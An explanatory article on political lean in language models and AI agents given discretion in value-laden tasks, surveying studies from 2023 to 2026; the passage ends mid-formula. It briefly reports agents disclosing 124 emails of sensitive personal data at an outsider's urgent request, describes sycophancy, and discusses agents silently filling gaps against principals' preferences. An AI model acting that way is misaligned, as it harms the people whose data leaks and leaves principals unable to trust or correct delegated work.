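# Political bias in language models that make value-laden decisions for people

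## What are political lean and discretion in a language model?

Political bias in a language model is a tendency to favour one side of a political dispute in what it writes or decides. Much of the research consists of asking models political questions and recording which way their answers fall. The subject has become more practical as people give models work that requires judgement, such as sorting applications, analysing contested data or casting a vote, and leave many of the choices to them. Whether a bias matters in such work depends on which way the model's outputs tend and how much room the task leaves for that tendency to have an effect.

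### Models and agents

A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given stretch of text, and it writes by repeating that step. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large collection of books and web pages. Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that nobody holds this material to any set of human values. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then rewarding the outputs that human raters, or other models standing in for them, prefer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, often by a customer for its own purpose.

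Other influences appear only when someone uses the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, usually from the company whose product it runs in. A persona is the character or set of beliefs a model expresses. It can come from a prompt ("you are a conservative economist"), from training, or from cues in the situation.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, web browsers and a computer interface among those tools, and notes that users often set the goal in ordinary language. Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an agent differs from older software because its user specifies a result and the system chooses how to reach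 it, whereas the user of a spreadsheet specifies each operation.

### Lean and its baseline

A political lean is a systematic tendency of a model's outputs towards one side of a political dispute, relative to a stated baseline. A single odd answer does not count. Most of the confusion comes from the choice of baseline, which could reasonably be the view of the median voter, an even split between the main parties, the balance of expert opinion, or the views of the principal.

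In a hypothetical city, 60 per cent of voters want a cap on rents, one of the two main parties supports the cap and the other opposes it, and most housing economists expect it to reduce the supply of rented homes. A model answers that a cap would protect sitting tenants but shrink supply, and that the city should reject it. This answer leans right relative to the median voter, who wants the cap. It also leans right relative to an even split between the parties, because it sides with one of them; an answer that only set out both cases would not. It has little or no lean relative to expert opinion, although an economist's forecast about supply does not by itself settle whether the city should accept the trade-off. Its lean relative to the principal's views depends on who asked, since the answer is roughly what a landlords' association would have written itself but argues against a tenants'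 union's position.

The right baseline depends on the use. An even split suits a public information service better than it suits a campaign office. For delegated work, the principal's own views are usually the natural baseline, since people delegate to get done what they would have done themselves. But a model with strong sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer it infers the user wants, would show almost no lean against that baseline and still be a poor adviser. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no perfectly neutral point exists, but that approximations are still worthwhile.

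*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies a version of the even split. A grader receives two reference texts, one slanted left and one slanted right, and places the model's response between them on a five-point scale, where 3 means balanced. The balanced point therefore depends on which reference texts are chosen. Replacing the right-wing text with a more extreme one moves the midpoint right, so the same response should score further left.

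The neutral point from which lean is measured can also shift without anyone deliberately changing it. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 sociopolitical topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier on the arguments for and against, then used it to find where the supposedly neutral passages fell between the two. The language of the prompt explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in that neutral point as the choice of model did. A claim that a model "leans left" is therefore incomplete without at least the baseline and the language of the test.

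### Discretion, and a shortlist of 20

Discretion means the choices that a task's instructions leave open. Riedl and Desai give an example from the law of agency. You tell your agent to send a document overnight, spend at most $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. One courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. Because you didn't name either, the agent may use either. The law treats this latitude as implied authority, which is the authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require.

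The courier example has no political stakes, but a value-laden task can, because doing it well depends partly on what one thinks is fair, important or harmful. More detailed principles help less with such tasks than one might hope. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate, and three sensible principles for replying: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. Which reply is best depends on how the principles are ranked. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the general point that "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" do not specify how to weigh one against the other in borderline cases, so someone has to decide.

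During training, that someone is the annotator who marks one answer as better than another. But the trained model may not reproduce the annotators' priorities. Buyl and colleagues found significant discrepancies between human preferences and how three widely used models of the time (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ranked principles. So people exercise discretion during training, and the finished model fills gaps again, perhaps differently, each time it does a job.

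Suppose a foundation has 200 grant applications and asks an agent to shortlist 20 "by public benefit". Before ranking them, the agent has to decide what "benefit" means. It might count the people a project reaches, or how much each of them gains. It might include or exclude people who live elsewhere or are not yet born. It has to weigh need (how badly off the beneficiaries are) against merit (how strong the plan and the track record are). It also has to decide which evidence to trust, since one applicant may offer a randomised trial and another the testimony of the people it serves.

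Suppose 18 applications do well however they are scored, and four others compete for the last two places. The agent scores each application out of ten for need and for merit, and the totals depend on how those two scores are weighted.

| Application | Need | Merit | Total, need weighted 70% | Total, merit weighted 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice for asylum seekers | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
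| Night shelter | 8 | 6 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Apprenticeships with local firms | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Parenting classes run by churches | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The legal advice and the shelter get the money if need carries 70 per cent of the weight, and the apprenticeships and the parenting classes get it if merit does. A thoughtful trustee could defend either weighting. Equal weights do not settle the choice, because three of the four projects then tie at 7. The scores are just as open to dispute. If the agent accepts clients' testimony as evidence and raises the merit of the legal advice from 5 to 8, that project scores 8.3 and ranks first even under the weighting that favours merit.

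Many readers would see a political difference between the two lists, even though nobody entered a political preference. One such list doesn't prove a lean. The agent would show a lean if it kept filling gaps like these in the same direction over many tasks.

US officials made real decisions of this kind in 2025, though they were choosing which grants to cut. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to help choose roughly $100 million in humanities funding to cancel. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, one staff member ran hundreds of grant descriptions through the model with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He testified that he had not defined the term and did not know how the model interpreted it. PBS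 reports that the projects labeled as DEI included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

Federal judge Colleen McMahon declared the terminations unlawful in May 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). The Miami Herald adds that she found the prompts ill-defined and lacking in context. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint, but she replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". The case is not evidence that the model had a lean of its own, because the officials wanted cuts of this general kind. It does show how much discretion a single undefined term can give a model, and the court left responsibility with the principal, the government.

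### Delegation and agency loss

The foundation faces what economists and political scientists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party hands work to another whose choices it cannot fully observe. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal would have chosen and what the agent's choices produce. According to the summary on adambrown.info, Kiewiet and McCubbins's *The Logic of Delegation* traces this loss partly to hidden action (the principal cannot know all that the agent does) and partly to hidden information (the principal cannot know all that the agent knows). The agent's own preferences are often part of that hidden information. Some loss is tolerable as long as the benefits of delegation outweigh its drawbacks.

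We can calculate the agency loss for the shortlist. Suppose the foundation's board would have weighted merit at 70 per cent if it had read everything, but the agent weighted need at 70 per cent. On the board's scale, the agent's two picks are worth 6.2 + 6.6 = 12.8 points and the two the board would have picked are worth 15.3, so the agency loss is 2.5 points. If the board had shared the agent's weighting, the same list would have involved no loss. The board sees 20 plausible projects, each with a sensible paragraph of reasons. To discover the loss, it would have to go through the 180 rejections, which is the work it delegated to the agent.

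Economic work on AI delegation often treats the agent's effort, rather than its political lean, as the hidden action. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses a principal who supplies an objective and sees only the final output, while the agent privately decides which model to run and how much computation to use. A well-designed contract can induce more effort, but political lean concerns the direction of the agent's judgments. An agent could use a great deal of computation on the foundation's applications and still rank them by a weighting the board would have refused.

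The human precedent is the civil servant. Laws and ministers settle only part of what an official must decide, and the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that the people who implement policy, such as police officers and social workers, ultimately determine what it is. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) measured how political disagreement inside a bureaucracy affects its work. The study linked US federal personnel records to voter registrations and to the contracts of more than 15,000 procurement officers, then compared each officer's contracts under politically aligned and misaligned administrations. Misalignment raised cost overruns by about 1 per cent of the initial contract value, which is about 6 per cent of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large contracts with uncertain outcomes. Survey evidence suggested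 that morale was the cause, as officials reported more effort when their own party held the White House.

AI agents are in the same situation, where instructions don't cover every case and the superior can't inspect every decision. But the same mechanism need not operate in a model, and we can't use the 6 per cent figure to predict anything about AI agents.

Researchers disagree about how far the comparison extends beyond that. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents with misaligned goals and private information are structurally equivalent to the agents of economic theory. Cheong and colleagues argue that the analogy fails in several ways. A human agent usually answers to one identifiable principal, whereas the model's trainer, its host, the application developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Liability cannot deter a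 system that has no assets or reputation. An AI agent also has no self-interest, though it can fail in ways that would look like disloyalty in a person. As an example, they cite agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner framed the request as urgent.

A model's lack of self-interest matters less for political lean than it first appears, because agency loss compares the agent's choices with those the principal would have made, regardless of motive. If a model weights need at 70 per cent because its training happened to favour that pattern, the board loses the same 2.5 points as it would if a clerk did so out of conviction. The remedies differ, since a clerk responds to pay and the threat of dismissal, while a model responds to instructions and training. The scale differs too. Buyl and colleagues observe that legal precedent builds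 up case by case, with time for review, while a deployed model can repeat its way of exercising discretion across millions of interactions at once. If a hundred foundations each employ a clerk, the clerks' different political leanings will partly cancel out, but if all the foundations use the same model, their decisions may all lean the same way.

### Three claims

Discussions of political bias in language models tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

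The claim that models express a political lean is about what they say about politics. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. Without a persona, the larger models trained to follow instructions fell mostly in the libertarian-left quadrant. The paper describes this as a tendency among models that engage reliably with the questions, and does not attribute a stable ideology to every one of them. Answering a questionnaire is also a different task from ranking grant applications.

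*A model assigned a belief acts on it.* To test this, a researcher instructs or trains an agent to hold a view, then checks whether the results of its work change. If they do, the task left enough discretion for a belief to affect the outcome. Because the researcher supplied the belief, the experiment doesn't show what the agent would have done without it.

*A model's default lean changes delegated work, and the principal does not notice.* This is the claim that should worry the foundation, and it is the hardest to establish. A test would need many shortlists that the agent produced with no assigned persona. The claim would hold if those lists departed from the board's own ranking in a consistent political direction and board members who looked at them missed it. Evidence for the other two claims makes this one more plausible but doesn't prove it, because a default lean may be much weaker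 than an assigned belief and may have very little effect when the board states its weights in the instructions.

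## Which way do current models lean?

Most tests place most language models left of centre by the standards of the country whose politics the test uses. Results differ on how far left the models are, and sometimes on which models are the exceptions. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, ranked as the most left-leaning major model in one study and the most right-leaning in others. A large Swedish study found no clear party preference in any model.

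Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their different methods. Researchers have given models questionnaires, compared their answers with survey data, shown the answers to ordinary readers, and had models vote on parliamentary motions and write essays. The newest scores below are from spring and summer 2026, for models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since moved on to the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 families, and a score for one version may not hold for the next.

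### Questionnaires

The most common method uses a political questionnaire written for people. The model rates each statement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a scoring formula converts the answers into a position on one or more axes. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three such questionnaires, ten times each, to 26 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 96 per cent of the models fell in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, and none fell on its right-hand side. On most axes, differences between models accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and random differences between runs accounted for the rest.

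A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. The Political Compass labels its vertical axis libertarian to authoritarian. SapplyValues, another of the three questionnaires, can be used to check that label because it scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism. The models' positions on the Compass axis had almost no correlation with their scores for authority (0.05) and a fairly strong negative correlation with their scores for progressivism (−0.64). A model in the "libertarian" half is therefore there mainly because its answers are socially progressive, and its position is a poor guide to how much power it would give the state.

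Questionnaires also force a choice. Sakhawat and colleagues told the models to prioritize analysis over refusing or hedging. This gets the questions answered, but it suppresses the refusing and hedging that many models do when a user raises the same subject.

Questionnaire scores also do not translate simply into behaviour. When the same models rated the political slant of about 1,000 news articles from late 2025, they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A reader whose idea of the centre was too far left would tend to label them as right-leaning. The models also recognised 19 per cent of "far left" articles but only 2 per cent of "far right" ones.

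The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, runs a dashboard that replaces the questionnaire with thousands of choices between two options and uses them to rank what each model favours and trusts. The dashboard covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It also forces models to choose, so even a model that would normally decline to take sides gets a ranking.

### Distance from survey respondents

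To find out whose views a model's answers resemble, researchers ask it the questions from an opinion survey many times, record how often it gives each answer, and compare the result with the answers of real groups of people. A position on a map does not show this resemblance. A common measure of the difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, counting both the share of answers that move and how many steps each one moves along the scale.

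Suppose a survey asks whether the government should cap rents, and the answers come out as follows.

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Party A's voters | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Party B's voters | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Party A's answers match the model's if 10 per cent of them move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", and then 20 per cent move from "disagree" to "agree". Each move covers one step, so the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A quicker way to get this number is to keep a running total of each set of answers from left to right, then add up the gaps between the two sets of totals. Party B's running totals are 40, 70 and 90 per cent and the model's are 0, 10 and 70, so the gaps are 40, 60 and 20 points and the distance is 1.2. On this question the model is four times as far from Party B's voters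 as from Party A's.

The measure takes the order of the answers into account, so a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts for less than a shift from one end of the scale to the other. But the distance also grows when a model's answers are too uniform. A model that answered "agree" every time would match the median answer of Party A's voters, yet its distance from them would be 0.7, more than twice that of the model in the table. A large distance can therefore mean that a model leans, that its answers vary less than those of a human population, or both.

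Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used this measure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) to compare models' opinions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. They found a gap between the models and the groups about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models they tested are now several generations old.

### Judgements by readers

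In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had members of the public judge whether models' answers were slanted. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). For each pair, respondents said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and in which direction.

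Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder left slant in the models of seven of the eight. Because Democrats saw it too, it is less likely that the perceived slant only reflects Republicans finding balanced text too left-wing.

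Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, and xAI's the second most. To them, the average answer from Google or DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was indistinguishable from a neutral one. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for two models, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents saw a left slant in its answers on 27 of 30 topics and none on the other three. An early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and they saw its answers as neutral on 21 topics, slanted left on six and slanted right on three.

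In one example, models were asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition, arguing that execution allows no second chance, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Respondents saw that answer as left-leaning. A Google model, told to be neutral, set out strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

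In a second experiment, the researchers added a short prompt asking for a neutral stance. The answers then used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to use the model. The effect on perceived slant was strongest among Republicans, the Polarization Research Lab reports. Since one instruction changed the ratings, much of the perceived slant must come from which arguments an answer includes and how firmly it concludes. The experiment does not show whether a model that hedges in an essay would also choose differently when ranking or selecting something.

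The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that readers again saw a noticeable left slant in every major model except Gemini, and now saw the strongest left slant in Grok. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above those that favoured their own side.

People's perceptions are an imperfect measure of bias. Hall told Harrison that people may find a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased, and that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly. Having AI models rate the answers would be cheaper, but Grimmer told Fox Business that the models could not assess bias in the way the respondents did. Anthropic and OpenAI use AI graders when they test their own models, and Hall makes the same objection to those tests.

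### Votes on real motions

Parliamentary records contain thousands of motions and show how every party voted on them, while questionnaires contain only a few dozen statements that someone chose and worded. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed each motion's persuasive preamble, gave each model only the proposed action, and told it to answer "for" or "against", with "abstain" as a third option for the Spanish motions.

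In all three countries, the models agreed most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with right-wing conservative and far-right ones. To place models and parties on the same map, the researchers used political scientists' existing scores for the parties' economic and social ideology. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's scores from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. When they left out each party in turn and predicted its scores, the predictions accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the political scientists' scores, though there were only 9 to 15 parties per country.

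The models' positions were less uniform than the paper's summary of them as centre-left and liberal-progressive suggests. In the Netherlands, they were near the progressive parties on economics but closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties, such as the Christian Democrats, on social questions. In Spain, they were between the moderate left and the centre.

A second experiment kept each motion the same and changed only the party named as its author. If a model supports 60 of 100 anonymous motions but only 45 when the prompt attributes them to a particular party, naming the party has reduced support by 15 percentage points. Naming right-wing conservative and far-right parties reduced support most clearly and consistently, especially with GPT-4o mini. Because the text of the motions never changed, the content of right-wing proposals can't easily explain this result.

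The agreement scores are less reliable because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, whatever the motions propose. The benchmark appeared in January 2026 but tested older and mostly small models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2, so it is better evidence about the method than about the models people use now.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead has models predict how members of the European Parliament voted. The models were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups, which the paper treats as a left-centrist bias. However, they predicted the far right better than the far left. Higher accuracy for a group may reflect how much training data covers it, or how predictably it votes, as much as any bias in its favor.

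A Danish team led by Stephanie Brandl tested newer models in February and March 2026, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They used candidate tests, online questionnaires that Danish voters use to compare their views with those of parliamentary candidates. All the chatbots came out in the centre or to the left of it, near parties such as the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen.

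The team also created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and had the chatbots recommend a party to each. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The skew was not simply towards the left, so a model's own position on a test is a poor guide to the advice it will give.

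### Short answers and long texts

People ask chatbots to answer questions or write something far more often than to vote on a motion. In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six newer models the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

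GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The share was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya (a model from the right-wing social network Gab), 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the remaining 93 per cent of its answers.

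OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The Post's thirty-word limit left little space for a second side. A critic who reran the questions on GPT-5.5 got similar results with the Post's instructions, but the share of left-only answers fell to 62 per cent without the word limit and to 34 per cent without any of the Post's instructions on length and style. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same changes reduced the share from 38 per cent to 17 and then to 9.

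Some of the questions were also odd tests of partisanship. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, a policy that many conservatives would reject. When the critic kept only questions on which both parties' positions had substantial support, 16 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and none of Claude's were left-only.

An answer can present both sides and still favour one, so the critic had AI graders score the answers to the remaining questions for preference. The graders found at least some leftward preference in 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 30 per cent of Claude's. The Post's figure of 80 per cent exaggerated how one-sided GPT-5.5 is in ordinary use, but the critic's method also found that it leans left.

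The largest study of longer writing, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), comes from Sweden. It combined 107 policy proposals, most from popular voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as a policy brief, a speech or a social media post. Each combination had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models received all 24,717 prompts between 30 July and 12 August 2026, shortly before the parliamentary election, and produced 148,302 responses.

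Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text on a five-point scale from wholly in favour of the proposal (+2) to wholly against (−2), with 0 for balanced or unclear texts. A model's position on an issue is its average score across all the writing tasks. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused three times. Excluding refusals, its position is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) ÷ 74 = −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

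To compare models with parties, the researchers averaged the gap between each model's position and each party's position across 97 of the issues. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party. But the average gap differed little from party to party, and none of the differences remained statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT was almost exactly as close to the Centre Party as to the Social Democrats. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models usually end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

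Two features of the design push the results in that direction. The study's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a supportive text. In the neutral condition, no model wrote mostly opposing texts about any proposal. The list of proposals also includes both "lower taxes" and "the rich should pay more tax", so a model that tends to argue for whatever the prompt mentions will support left-wing and right-wing proposals alike, and its average score will be near the middle.

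The distance measure has a similar effect. The voter guides offer no neutral answer, so every party's position is 1 or 2 points away from zero. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be closest to whichever party gave the fewest strong answers, regardless of that party's politics. This matters most for GPT, whose texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 issues.

The study is therefore good evidence that none of the models promotes a party, but weaker evidence that they have no lean. The team had also not finished checking the automatic labels against those of human coders. The evidence is firmer that explicit instructions largely overrode whatever default the models had. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, the models produced arguments for it in 83 to 93 per cent of cases, and when the prompt called it a bad idea, they produced arguments against it in 97 per cent or more.

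### Why the findings differ

| Study | Models tested | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, January 2026 | Older and mostly small models, such as GPT-4o mini | Vote on motions from three parliaments | Centre-left, far from right-wing parties |
| University of Copenhagen, February–March 2026 | Versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen | Answer Danish candidate tests | Centre or left of centre |
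| Schaul, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Arya | Answer US political questions in 30 words | Many left-only answers, except from Gemini |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, July–August 2026 | GPT Chat Latest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large | Write Swedish texts | Near the middle, with Grok further right on several issues |

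Part of the difference comes from which country supplies the baseline. GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare counted as left-leaning in the Post's test, but Sweden already funds healthcare publicly. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar US writing study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. *Clash of Languages* found that the language of the prompt can also move a model's neutral point.

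Differences between countries cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Denmark and Sweden have similar politics and the two studies still seem to disagree. They differ largely in how they describe their results. Both found models close to the Social Democrats, a position the Danish researchers called the centre or left of centre and the Swedish researchers called the middle.

The task seems to matter more. DeepSeek V4 Pro was included in both summer tests. It gave left-only answers to 70 per cent of the Post's questions, but its Swedish texts, like those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral, showed no significant party preference. The two tests differed in country and scoring as well as task. The rerun of the Post's test is a cleaner comparison because it changed only the instructions on length and style, and this cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers by more than half. Models can also change their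 answers when the person asking states a party allegiance, which most of these tests leave out.

Much of the remaining difference between the studies' results comes from how they scored answers. The Post counted an answer as balanced if it mentioned both sides, even if it then recommended one of them. The Swedish scale measures how strongly a text supports a proposal, so an average near zero can mean that every text was balanced or that strong texts on opposite sides cancelled out. The distinction matters to someone who delegates work, because an agent that argues hard for each side half the time has no average lean, but any single piece of its work may be badly slanted.

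Taken together, the tests suggest that most models' political answers lean moderately left of the national centre. The lean is stronger when a model has to choose between options or answer briefly than when it can write at length.

### Grok, Gemini and the Chinese models

Grok is the clearest exception in the Swedish data. Bruinsma and colleagues found that its texts were more favourable to deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and allowing life sentences for teenagers than the other models' texts were. Grok scored +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. Wording cannot easily explain the pattern, because Grok opposed adding a third legal gender but supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act, and these proposals point in opposite directions.

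That is hard to reconcile with American readers rating Grok the most left-slanted model in 2025. Grok has changed since then. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. The choice of topics also affects the results. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. On transgender rights, its answer was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone had adjusted the model on particular subjects. If so, Grok's average lean depends heavily on how many questions about migration, crime and gender a test contains.

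Findings about Gemini also conflict. Readers and the Post both found it the most balanced model, but *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a study of 19 models in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, found that it strongly favoured progressive values. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, the researchers had each model describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850 rather than answer political questions. They then gave each description back to the model that wrote it and had that model rate how favourably the text portrayed the person. They tagged the figures with values such as human rights or market regulation to work out which values went with more favourable descriptions.

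Gemini described public figures more warmly when the researchers associated them with progressive values and environmentalism, and Grok did the same for figures associated with conservative nationalism. A model can therefore give both sides of every policy question and still describe one side's politicians more kindly. For delegated work, these descriptions may be a better test of bias than policy questions, because someone who requests a briefing on public figures hasn't asked for political opinions and has less reason to check for them.

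The same study found a broader divide between countries. Western models wrote more favourably about figures associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability and economic control, and were more critical of people the Chinese state regards as dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured supporters of free markets. Two Chinese models also differed markedly from each other, with Alibaba's Qwen more international in outlook and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan closer to domestic Chinese views.

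The title's claim about creators goes further than these correlations support. Models from Chinese and American companies differ in their training text, the laws their developers must obey and the choices the developers' staff make, and the portraits do not separate these influences. The same model also often portrayed a person differently when prompted in Chinese than in English. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the individual effects may be relatively small but could add up given how widely people use the models.

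Chinese models differ from Western ones in how they treat the state, dissidents and China itself, which a questionnaire about taxes and abortion would not detect. On Western policy questions, they do not stand out in the same way. DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty in the Post's test, as GPT-5.5 did, and its Swedish texts resembled those of Claude and Mistral.

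## Is a lean a fixed property of the model?

A test score helps someone choose a model for a job only if the model shows the same lean in that job as it did on the test. Some researchers think a model has stable values that a good enough test will reveal. Others think the values it expresses depend on who seems to be asking and what the task is, so a score may not hold outside the test.

### The case for stable values

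*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) makes the best case for the first view. It tests whether a model's choices are consistent across thousands of separate comparisons. If the choices were arbitrary, they would contradict one another and no single ranking would fit them.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a national carbon tax in the United States. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. Almost 125,000 pairs are possible, so an algorithm selected about 9,000, concentrating on those where the model's preference was still unclear. The researchers presented each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order, because some models favour one letter regardless of what it stands for.

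A statistical procedure then gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model tends to choose it. Each utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two averages are 0.5 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.5), a 69 per cent chance of choosing x. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

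Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fitted utilities on choices left out of the fitting. They report that the utilities correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of these choices for GPT-4o, while the same procedure applied to a random chooser predicted 50.3 per cent. Circular preferences, where a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, occurred less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models. Across the 23 models, the utilities fitted better for models with higher scores on a general-knowledge exam, and the more capable models also had more similar utilities.

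Further checks support the idea that the utilities reflect something in the model. In large models, a simple linear formula could estimate the utilities from the model's internal activations almost as accurately as they could be inferred from its choices, but in small models it did little better than chance. The rankings barely changed when the researchers translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put a long, unrelated programming task in front of the question. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

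The researchers used 150 US policy proposals to compare the models' utilities with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages. The models clustered closely together on a map whose main dimension separated left from right. Another language model, told to imitate the politicians, supplied their positions, so the map is only a rough guide to where the models stand relative to real politicians. The consistency of the models' own choices doesn't depend on those imitations, and people who hold the opposing view have to explain it.

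### Exchange rates between lives

The same method produced the study's best-known result. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

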